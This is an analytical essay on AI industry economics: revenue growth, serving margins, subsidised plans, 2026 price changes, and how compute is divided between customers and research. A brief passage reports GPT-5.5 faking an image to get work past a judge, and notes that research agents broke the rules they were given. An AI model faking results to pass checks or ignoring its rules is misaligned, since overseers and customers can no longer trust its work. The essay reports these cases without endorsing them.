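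Most of the growth must have been new demand for AI of some kind. Menlo Ventures, cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimated business spending on API access to AI models at $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Anthropic earned twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even allowing for its subscriptions, it could not have grown so much just by taking the customers its rivals had in 2025.

The slowdown in the third quarter is harder to interpret. Revenue rose by $5.2 billion, compared with $6.9 billion in the quarter before, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Mowshowitz blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He says that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data held back Fable, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because OpenAI began releasing it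 on 3 September, less than four weeks before the quarter ended. OpenAI's Codex is a more likely cause, since the Hindustan Times reports that its daily use rose tenfold between early August and late October.

The newspaper also gives two explanations that do not depend on a rival releasing a better model. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers of Anthropic, had been pushing staff to use in-house tools. Other companies had started to limit their engineers' spending on AI after a brief craze for using as many tokens as possible. Spending limits slow the growth of total demand, but a programmer switching from Claude Code to Codex does not change it. Anthropic's revenue falls short in either case, and the published figures do not separate the two.

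Developers that all slowed down together would give up only the sales that come from new demand, so it matters how many sales come instead from customers switching between developers. Anthropic's growth since 2025 suggests a lot of new demand, and its weak quarter suggests that relative quality also matters. Mowshowitz expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5, released in late September. A recovery would support his explanation for the slowdown, but it could again reflect switching.

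Selling more AI is also different from selling a stronger model at a higher price. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic presented Opus 5 as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. He thinks most tasks don't need a model as large as Fable. If customers mostly move to Opus, that would suggest they want reliability at a moderate price more than the largest model available. Anthropic's revenue from each model before and after Opus 5 came out would test this much better than its total revenue. Prices below cost could also have inflated these sales.

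### Science, medicine and defence

Developers often say the greatest benefits of stronger models will come in science and medicine. Amodei makes a version of this claim with his example of a drug company that would pay ten times more for doctoral-level biochemistry. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI says the model brings major progress in scientific discovery, mathematics and health. It says Astra can inspect data directly in specialist software and help researchers decide what to investigate next.

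Some evidence supports the scientific part of the case. Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on workflows that researchers took from their own work. In results listed by Snorkel AI, Astra completed 68.1% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 63.3% and Fable 5.1 40%. Differences that large between models released in the same month suggest that a laboratory could gain a lot from choosing the best one. They do not show how much faster it would make discoveries, because much research takes place outside a computer, as in Kevin Scott's example of particle physics.

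Customer reports are more specific but less reliable. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a customer working in genomics says the model chooses statistical tests to rule out misleading explanations and checks its results by independent methods. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked similar habits. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and this customer gives no figures for how often the model gets this right.

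The claim about medicine has the least support. OpenAI reports better performance on health questions, but a new drug still has to go through trials in patients, which a stronger model does not directly shorten. Better models might help researchers choose better drugs to test, but confirming that would take years.

OpenAI's case for further capability gains in defence concerns computer security. It says Astra is much better at finding unknown software flaws and writing programs that exploit them, which could help defenders repair the flaws first. It also acknowledges that this ability calls for stronger safeguards. Defenders therefore need better models partly because attackers may get them. This demand is real, and governments might pay a lot to meet it, but it would shrink if attackers' models stopped improving.

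### Better tools instead of better models

Some of these gains might not require a better model. In the earlier example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the 20-step task 36% of the time. If a checking program finds and fixes four out of five mistakes as they happen, only 1% of steps still go wrong, and the success rate rises to 82%, the same as for a model that gets 99% of steps right.

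Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that progress on long computer tasks depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on agents that remember the state of the whole task, follow changes on the screen and catch their own mistakes. Developers could provide some of these abilities through the scaffold or harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

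The harness can make a large difference to an agent's score. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, letting an agent send several actions at once raised the share of tasks completed from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7, but only from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) goes further by giving agents a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, which also makes its scores hard to compare with those of agents that can only click and type.

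The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better tools as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newest models it tested more software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both had this kind of support, and Fable 5 still did almost twice as well. Fable 5 had a higher spending limit, though, at $150 per project against $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly to cover its higher price per token.

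Checking works only if the checker can recognise a mistake. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold using older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. A checker would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and current agents are weak at operating the software this requires. Better checking of such work may therefore need a better model.

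The AI reviewers of the failed research papers identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents failed to pick out the ones that warranted starting again. Kirgis and colleagues had already given the agents reviewers, a research log and rules about how long to explore, but the agents broke some of the rules. A stricter harness could enforce the rules, but it could not easily give the agents the judgement to tell a promising idea from a dead end.

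For now, tools are probably the cheaper way to improve results where mistakes are easy to detect, as in code with good automatic tests, while stronger models matter more where mistakes are hard to detect. Relying on tools would weaken the case for larger training runs but would not necessarily reduce demand for chips. Repeated attempts and critic models use tokens, so each gain in reliability made this way raises the cost of serving the task.

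## Subsidised use and the repricing of 2026

Until 2026, users often did not pay for the extra tokens that retries and checking use up. A programmer on a $200 monthly plan could use tokens worth thousands of dollars at API prices. If bargains like this created much of the demand for compute, that demand should have shrunk when the bargains ended. AI developers made heavy use more expensive in the spring of 2026 and cut token prices in September, so the year was a rough test of what customers would buy at closer to full price.

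### Who subsidises whom

Investors subsidise users when a developer charges less than its serving cost and covers the gap with money it has raised. Anthropic seems to have done this in 2024. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* puts Anthropic's margin that year at −94%, which would mean it spent $1.94 for every dollar of sales. Jacobin's *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026) describes such pricing as a strategy of making users dependent before charging them full price.

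Light subscribers subsidise heavy ones under any flat plan because both pay the same. Businesses have taken advantage of this too. In February 2026, personal plans made up 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products, according to Axios, citing customer spending data from the corporate card company Ramp.

Cloud partners subsidise a developer when they rent it chips below the market price, as Microsoft reportedly does for OpenAI. A discount for a long contract is not in itself a subsidy, because the developer gives up the right to leave early in return. Anthropic pays much less for compute under multi-year contracts than at short notice, but that does not show that Google or Amazon is subsidising it.

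Employers can also push staff to use more tokens than they would choose to pay for. Some teams at Tesla ranked employees by the tokens they used, according to reporting quoted in *AI's Affordability Crisis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). This use is not strictly subsidised, because the employer pays the developer's normal price. But employees decide how many tokens to use and pay nothing for them, so they can still use more than are worth the price.

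### Why coding agents broke flat-rate plans

A coding agent can use far more tokens than a person chatting with a model, who can read only so many answers a day. The agent reads files, runs a program, looks at the errors and tries again, and at each step the model may have to reprocess much of the earlier work. If a chat user sends 30 messages a day and each uses 2,000 tokens, the total is 60,000. An agent that takes 100 steps and processes 20,000 tokens at each step uses two million on a single task, and a programmer can run several agents at once.

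Flat plans also attract the customers who cost the most to serve. A $200 monthly plan appeals to someone who expects to use $5,000 worth of compute at API prices, but has little appeal for someone who would use $50 worth. As agents improve, the plan becomes more valuable to heavy users and more expensive for the seller to provide.

To measure the discount that subscribers receive, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks until it reached each plan's limits. According to DSHR's Blog, a $200 monthly subscription provided tokens worth $8,000 from Anthropic or $14,000 from OpenAI at API list prices.

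A company that resells a developer's models can face a real cost close to the list price. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sold its coding assistant Copilot for a flat fee and paid Anthropic for some of the models Copilot used. If a subscriber's agent used twice as many Claude tokens, GitHub owed Anthropic more but collected the same fee.

### From tighter limits to lower prices

Anthropic first responded with usage limits, which it had already adjusted by July 2025. A tighter limit does not change the subscription price, but subscribers who would have exceeded it get fewer tokens.

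In April 2026, the journalist Ed Zitron reported on internal Microsoft documents showing that the weekly cost of running GitHub Copilot had nearly doubled since January. Microsoft planned to pause new sign-ups for student and paid individual plans, tighten limits and eventually charge by the token.

New models were also getting more expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than its predecessor and that OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5. That month Anthropic moved one small company to token billing, and the company's chief executive said its spending rose sevenfold on the first day. By late June, according to DSHR's Blog, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had all moved customers from subscriptions to token billing. PromptKing, which sells software for tracking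 AI costs, says in its *Vendor Playbook* (2026) that Anthropic also put a monthly cap on subscribers' automated use on 15 June.

Repricing can raise a developer's revenue while reducing its demand for compute. Suppose a company pays $200 for use that would cost $1,400 at list price. If it switches to paying list price per token and halves its use, it pays $700. The developer earns three and a half times as much from that company and needs half the compute to serve it. Some of the growth in AI revenue during the spring and summer may have come from this sort of repricing, so revenue alone is a poor guide to how much customers still use the product.

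Prices began to fall in September. OpenAI halved the API prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic also made large cuts, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*, which summarises a TechCrunch report of 6 November. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that typical work costs about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The company attributed both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins.

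Customers care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token, and the two can move in opposite directions. If tokens become 20% cheaper but an agent uses 50% more of them, the task costs 20% more. Failed attempts also raise the price of a finished task. A model that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $10 per finished task, while one that costs $6 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $7.50. Anthropic's 40% figure is therefore more useful than a list of token prices, although it comes from the seller and does not separate lower prices from greater efficiency.

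### What Anthropic spends on serving its customers

Anthropic's IPO filing replaced a lot of guesswork about serving costs with figures. Tom's Hardware reported those figures for two half-years and estimated the most that Anthropic could have spent on free use.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Serving cost | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free use, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
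| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | 88 cents | 15 cents |
| The same with free use added | 98 cents | 19 cents |

In early 2025, revenue from Anthropic's paying customers barely covered the cost of serving both them and its free users. A year later, revenue from paying customers was more than five times the cost of serving both groups.

Outsiders had expected much lower margins. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, whereas the filing implies about 85% for the half-year. Axios wrote in the spring that AI companies effectively lose money on every complex query, although the same article put Anthropic's 2025 margin at about 40%.

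The 85% depends on some accounting choices. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic's revenue includes the cloud companies' cut of Claude sales. Partner fees and marketing take another 19 cents of each dollar. But even if Anthropic excluded all of that from its revenue, serving would take only about 18% of the rest.

Cheap chips from partners can't explain the margin either, unless the discount is enormous. Anthropic's customers pay nearly seven times what it spends on serving them, so the margin would disappear only if the market price of that compute were about seven times what Anthropic pays.

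A more serious objection is that serving cost excludes the cost of developing the model. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep paying for new ones to maintain its sales. Counting half of research and development as a cost of revenue would cut the first-half margin to about 55.5%. OnlyCFO admits that this share is arbitrary, but even if every expense were counted, Anthropic would have needed only about 4% more revenue to break even in that half-year.

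Investors' money cannot have paid for much of the use, because Anthropic still has most of it. According to Zvi's review of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The $9.4 billion difference also had to help pay for training.

### What one $200 plan costs

At Anthropic's average serving cost of 14.6 cents per dollar of revenue, $8,000 worth of tokens costs about $1,170 to serve, so Anthropic loses about $970 a month on a subscriber who uses the whole allowance of the $200 plan. The plan breaks even at about $1,370 of use at list price (200 ÷ 0.146). A subscriber who uses $1,000 worth gets an 80% discount from list price, and Anthropic keeps $54 after serving costs.

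At the average serving cost, Anthropic's heaviest subscribers cost it about six times what they pay. DSHR's Blog took the SemiAnalysis test to mean that Anthropic subsidised some customers by up to 40 times, but that treats list price as the cost, and list price also has to cover research, partners and profit. Four months after the blog called it implausible that tokens sold for four times what they cost, Anthropic's average was closer to seven times.

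The subsidy was much larger in 2025. At the ratio for the first half of that year, the same plan would have broken even at about $230 of use, and the $6,000 of use that Kantrowitz described to Amodei would have cost around $5,300 to serve. Amodei's statement that Anthropic was not losing money could still have been true of subscribers as a group.

Whether the plan makes money overall depends on how many subscribers use it heavily. Suppose a light subscriber uses $500 worth of tokens and a heavy one uses the full $8,000. Ten subscribers pay $2,000 in total. Serving them costs about $1,830 if one is heavy, which leaves a small profit, and about $2,920 if two are, which is a loss of more than $900. A modest shift from chatting to running agents can therefore make the plan unprofitable.

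These results are rough because the average ratio divides serving cost by what customers paid, and subscribers and large companies often pay less than list price. Metered use made up about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If the remaining customers used three dollars' worth of tokens for every dollar they paid, serving a dollar's worth at list price would cost 10.5 cents. The full allowance would then cost about $840 to serve, and the plan would break even at about $1,900 of usage at list price. A heavy user may cost more to serve, however, if they prefer a model with a lower margin or use it when Anthropic has to rent extra compute at short notice.

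The accounts also leave out the sales a developer gives up when chips are scarce. If Anthropic could sell the same tokens to someone else at list price, serving the heaviest subscriber would mean giving up $8,000 of revenue to earn $200, even though the compute costs only $1,170. Anthropic would then have a reason to limit even some profitable subscribers.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

The best figures for OpenAI come from audited accounts for 2025 that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains. They are less reliable than a public filing but better than the estimates previously available. The table lists them beside Anthropic's figures from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

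| | Revenue | Operating loss | Total costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $20.9bn | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2025 | $2.5bn | $5.2bn | $3.10 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | $1.3bn | $1.04 |

Anthropic spent more per dollar of revenue than OpenAI in 2025, so the leaked accounts don't show that OpenAI's business is inherently worse. But their finances seem to have diverged since then. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, according to Financial Times figures that Freedom Bunker repeats.

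Serving its models was probably not the main cause of OpenAI's loss in 2025, since Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company's revenue exceeded its inference costs while GPT-5 was its leading model. Jacobin puts the cost of running ChatGPT much higher, at $17 billion a year, but the origin of that figure is unclear. It is close to OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft in 2025, so it seems too high unless use grew a lot or very little of those payments went on training.

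OpenAI probably still subsidises more use than Anthropic does. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and its flat plan was more generous in the SemiAnalysis test. To break even on a subscriber who used the plan's full allowance, worth $14,000 at list price, OpenAI would have to serve those tokens for 1.4% of that price. Its reported discount from Microsoft may also make its serving costs look lower than they would be elsewhere.

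### Demand that exceeds compute

Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute capacity. Amodei had said much the same in May. According to AI Productivity's account of a CNBC report, he had planned for roughly tenfold growth, but demand was eight times higher than that.

Anthropic's spending also supports its claim of a compute shortage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic expects to use more in the near term. It would have had little reason to spend so much on relieving the shortage if it had invented it to impress investors.

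But a shortage at one price does not reveal how much customers would buy at a higher one. Anthropic's gross margin shows that the shortage did not come from selling below cost on average, but not that customers would have paid more. Anthropic cut prices in September while it was still short of compute. Competition is the most likely reason, since OpenAI cut its own prices that month. Anthropic also decides how much compute to keep for research, which partly determines how much is available to customers.

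The direct effect of price cuts explains little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same use, revenue would have grown by about 52% in the third quarter.

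### Ramp's spending data

Ramp can see more directly what businesses buy, because it tracks payments by more than 70,000 of them in the United States. UA.News reports that their token spending rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% across August and September. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that spending grew another 1.65% in October while the average price per million tokens fell 21%, which implies that businesses used about 29% more tokens that month.

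Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded in an interview that the "Jevons paradox broke", according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheap power. In AI, people usually take the paradox to mean that each price cut raises total spending. This seemed to hold in July at Vercel, a company that gives software developers access to Claude. Its token use rose 59% and its spending rose 37% while the average price fell 13.6%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

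Spending stalled in the autumn, but use kept growing. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the stall more to falling prices than to falling demand. This matters for compute because a developer needs chips to process tokens whatever it charges for them. But if customers are moving to smaller models, demand for chips grows more slowly than token use. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

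Anthropic's quarterly results may also hide the slowdown. Its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, but a 42% jump in July followed by two flat months would account for most of that. But Ramp's customers are not typical of all Anthropic's customers, and monthly figures are erratic. Token spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, a much stronger figure than the one for October as a whole.

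Supporters of the boom had hoped that agents working day and night would use enough tokens to make up for lower prices. Ramp's economists looked for signs of these agents in weekend use. If agents worked evenly through the week, Sunday would account for about 14% of tokens. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share was 9.8% in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. Employees at work therefore still seem to start most business use, though weekend use may have grown more slowly than weekday use rather than fallen.

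Ramp sells a tool for controlling token spending, which may bias its advice that customers are spending too much. The Paypers' *Ramp launches AI Token Spend Management* repeats Ramp's claim that one in three businesses using the tool found work they could move to cheaper models. Ramp also shares many investors with Anthropic, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Neither interest changes the fact that the payments were made.

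### Who kept buying

Some use stopped once employers looked at the bill. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, and that its chief operating officer said it was hard to link the rising cost of Claude to better results for customers. DSHR's Blog quotes reports that Tesla capped most employees' AI spending at $200 a week, after some engineers had been using thousands of dollars' worth, and that Red Hat limited its developers to $300 a month. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that Altman called corporate concern about costs the "most fair criticism of AI so far".

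An employer that sets a cap has decided that tokens beyond it are not worth their price, though it may value the tokens within it highly. Tesla's cap exempts test versions of products from xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, so it may shift some use to those products instead of ending it.

The heaviest spenders cut back, but their spending has so far recovered. Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. These firms spent almost $10,000 per employee in July, less in August and September, and about $10,200 in October. The median firm spent $16.32. Engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, although customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

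Many of the biggest buyers are start-ups that rely on venture capital. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) describes one example, in which the investment firm Coatue backed both Anthropic and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, one of Anthropic's largest customers. If Cursor sells Claude to programmers at a loss, Coatue's money helps pay for their tokens and also counts towards Anthropic's revenue. But Cursor also has paying customers, so investors fund only the part of its bill that those customers do not cover. That part would not appear as a subsidy in Anthropic's accounts.

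Another part of Anthropic's demand comes from developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to restrict it and does not disclose in its amended filing how much revenue is at stake, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

### How much compute demand rests on subsidy

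Subsidised use probably accounts for a small part of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026. Suppose half its serving cost in the first half of the year went on subscribers who paid less than they cost. That is a generous guess, because flat plans brought in only about a fifth of revenue. Adding the highest estimate for free use gives $1.8 billion, or about 20% of its $8.95 billion compute bill. Subsidies were far more important in 2024 and early 2025, and they may have helped create habits that customers now pay for. Employers' enthusiasm and start-ups' venture money could still be inflating sales at full price. If either ran out, a few hundred companies could sharply cut Anthropic's revenue by spending less.

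Subsidy probably explains more of OpenAI's demand for inference, because so many of its users pay nothing and its heaviest subscribers use so much for a flat fee. Calculating how much more would require separate figures for the cost of serving free users, subscribers and API customers. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027, and its prospectus may be the first public document to give those figures.

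## How much compute goes to customers and how much to research

Measured by cost, paying customers used about a quarter of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Free users accounted for a small additional share, and roughly two-thirds went to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Serving current users therefore can't directly explain most of the compute bill. Customer demand may explain the rest indirectly, if the research is meant to win next year's customers. But a developer might also do the research to keep up with rivals or to build models that speed up its own work, in which case it could keep scaling for some time after its sales stopped growing.

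### OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with $1.8 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it was spreading the research bill over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Without the doubling, research and development would be 69% of the total instead of 74%, and with a four-year spread it would be 80%. The total leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the models' users received more compute than the $1.8 billion covers.

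The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research and development compute. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that a model generates). For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

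The small share spent on final training runs also affects competition. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns this can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Exploring first is then profitable only if the leader can keep its findings secret or earn enough before others catch up.

In 2025 OpenAI's spending shifted towards users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent $8.3 billion on research and development compute and about $8.8 billion on inference. Citing reports in The Information, they estimate that inference for paying users took $4.5 billion and inference for free users around $4 billion. Paying users therefore accounted for about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending, almost the same share as at Anthropic a year later. The main difference between the two companies was that OpenAI spent far more on free users.

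### What Anthropic's filing reveals

Anthropic's prospectus made it possible to follow the same division over time. The table combines its figures with the estimates for OpenAI.

| | Total compute | Serving paying and free users | Training, research and internal use | Share for training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8bn | $1.8bn | $5.0bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17bn | $8.8bn | $8.3bn | 49% |
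| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | at most $1.14bn | at least $1.20bn | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | at most $3.02bn | at least $5.93bn | at least 66% |

Anthropic itself reported its total compute and the cost of serving paying customers. US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in a prospectus but not of half-year figures, so an auditor may not have checked the half-year figures here. The requirement covers the 2025 totals, such as the $7.3 billion compute bill that Mowshowitz repeats from the Wall Street Journal.

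Tom's Hardware estimated the share for training, research and internal use by subtracting the serving cost and its own upper limit for free use from the total. If free use had cost nothing, that share would be 73%. It also includes inference, because Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code and run experiments.

OpenAI's compute bill rose by about $10 billion between 2024 and 2025, and serving users accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Anthropic's rose by $6.6 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but at least 71% of that increase went to training, research and internal use.

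Anthropic's result is surprising given Amodei's toy model, in which unexpectedly strong demand leaves less compute for research. Demand in early 2026 far exceeded what he had planned for, yet research's share rose. Cheaper serving explains part of this, since Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its serving cost only slightly more than doubled. But the company also had customers it could not serve, and it could have used some of its research chips to serve them. It does not disclose how it divides compute between customers and research.

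### Serving a customer or running an experiment

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes dividing compute between customers and research as a question of opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the chips could have done. A developer that already has its chips pays little more to run them, since electricity costs much less than the hardware, whereas a factory has to buy more raw material for each extra item. The developer will therefore keep its chips busy whenever it can, and has to decide how to divide them between customers and research.

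Microsoft faced this choice in the quarter before the article appeared. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that new AI chips went first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to its researchers, with the remainder going to customers of Azure, its cloud service. She said Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft accepted slower growth in Azure because it expected to earn more from its own products over time.

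Anthropic brought in about $6.85 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it could have sold more at the same price, a research experiment that used $1 million of compute would have meant giving up nearly $7 million in sales. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the company told investors in a draft prospectus that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

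That average overstates the sacrifice if extra customers would come only at lower prices. If Anthropic had to cut all its prices by 5% to sell 10% more, its revenue would rise by 4.5%, or about $730 million, and its serving cost by about $240 million. Each extra dollar spent on compute would then bring in only about $3 in revenue.

An experiment can still be worth more than the sales it displaces. Suppose an experiment that uses $1 million of compute, and so displaces $7 million of sales, has a one-in-twenty chance of making serving 2% cheaper. Anthropic was spending about $4.8 billion a year on serving, so success would free $95 million of compute a year, for an expected gain of about $4.8 million. If customers are waiting, Anthropic can sell the freed compute at nearly seven times its cost, which raises the expected gain to about $33 million. A shortage therefore makes experimenting more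 expensive, but it also makes a discovery that saves compute more valuable. It discourages research more when the benefits will come only after the shortage has ended.

Some research costs almost nothing in lost sales. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used most of a cluster of one million Amazon chips for inference. In the evening it trained on some of the chips, then paused those runs during the day when customers returned. But night-time capacity isn't enough for all of Anthropic's research, which takes up most of its compute.

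Stratechery also uses opportunity cost to help explain why Anthropic made Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026, available only to selected organisations. Anthropic said this was because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Stratechery accepts that such risks are real, but infers from Anthropic's situation that the company also lacked the compute to offer the model to subscribers who pay a flat fee.

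Stratechery expects OpenAI to be strongly tempted to move chips from ChatGPT's free users to coding agents that businesses will pay for, at least until advertising brings in more money. This could give businesses more compute without reducing the amount available for research.

### Why GPT-5 needed a smaller training run

Spending can also move between stages within research and development. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor. Every earlier GPT model had probably used more than the one before it. Someone who looked only at the final training run might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

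The main reason was that developers changed how they trained models. They had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the long training run on text, as on post-training, which includes learning from graded attempts at tasks. Around September 2024, they found ways to use additional post-training to teach models to reason. Epoch estimates that developers could use these methods to match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

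| Illustrative cost | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | $200m | $2m | $202m |
| With the new reasoning methods | $20m | $2m | $22m |

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models need more compute for each post-training experiment, and OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks to train the model on. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding, so competition seems to have pushed OpenAI towards a smaller final run that it could finish sooner. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch doubts that this was decisive.

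OpenAI's total research compute rose in 2025 because the company was running more experiments. GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was cheaper.

Epoch expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training was cheap to expand only because it started so small. If it grows tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggests, the $2 million in the example becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. Post-training then costs ten times as much as pre-training, so tripling it would almost triple the whole training bill. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. A shortage of good tasks could delay that increase. It is also unclear what to count, since a developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and the large model's cost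 then arguably belongs to both.

### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

Each of these stages has to pay for itself eventually. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate, cited earlier, that GPT-5 failed to do so rests on several assumptions. They had no revenue figures for GPT-5 alone, so they counted all of OpenAI's sales between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, a figure they raised in March 2026 after receiving new information. Of the remaining $2 billion, about $1.7 billion went on staff, marketing and administration for the products. OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%.

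Sevilla and colleagues' $5 billion figure for research and development covers only the four months before GPT-5's launch, so it leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 depended on. When they extended the period to include GPT-5.2, the models still had not recovered their development costs. By early March 2026, the models had earned about $4 billion after inference costs but had cost more than $7 billion to develop. The researchers thought three more months might close the gap, but at February's rate of $700 million a month it would take more than four.

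They also reply on OpenAI's behalf that even a model that loses money demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and helps the company raise money for the next model, which may earn far more. Much of the research also carries over to later models. If 60% of the $5 billion belonged to those models, GPT-5's own share would be $2 billion, and it would have broken even before other operating costs were counted. But the later models would then carry the other $3 billion, so moving the cost helps only if some later generation earns enough to cover it.

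Company-wide figures avoid the problem of dividing research costs among models. In 2025 OpenAI had about $4.3 billion left after inference costs but spent roughly $15 billion on research and development. Revenue from existing models therefore could not have covered the development of new ones, and investors had to fund the difference. In the first half of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, more than the roughly $5.93 billion it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Revenue from its customers could pay for that compute, even though serving them used much less compute.

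### Using AI to build AI

A model that helps its developer do research is useful before it has any customers. If AI let Anthropic get the same research results with 20% less compute, it would have saved about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026. A developer that spent $500 million on research compute would have saved only $100 million from the same reduction. Developers gain more from automating research as they spend more on it, so this incentive grows as scaling continues.

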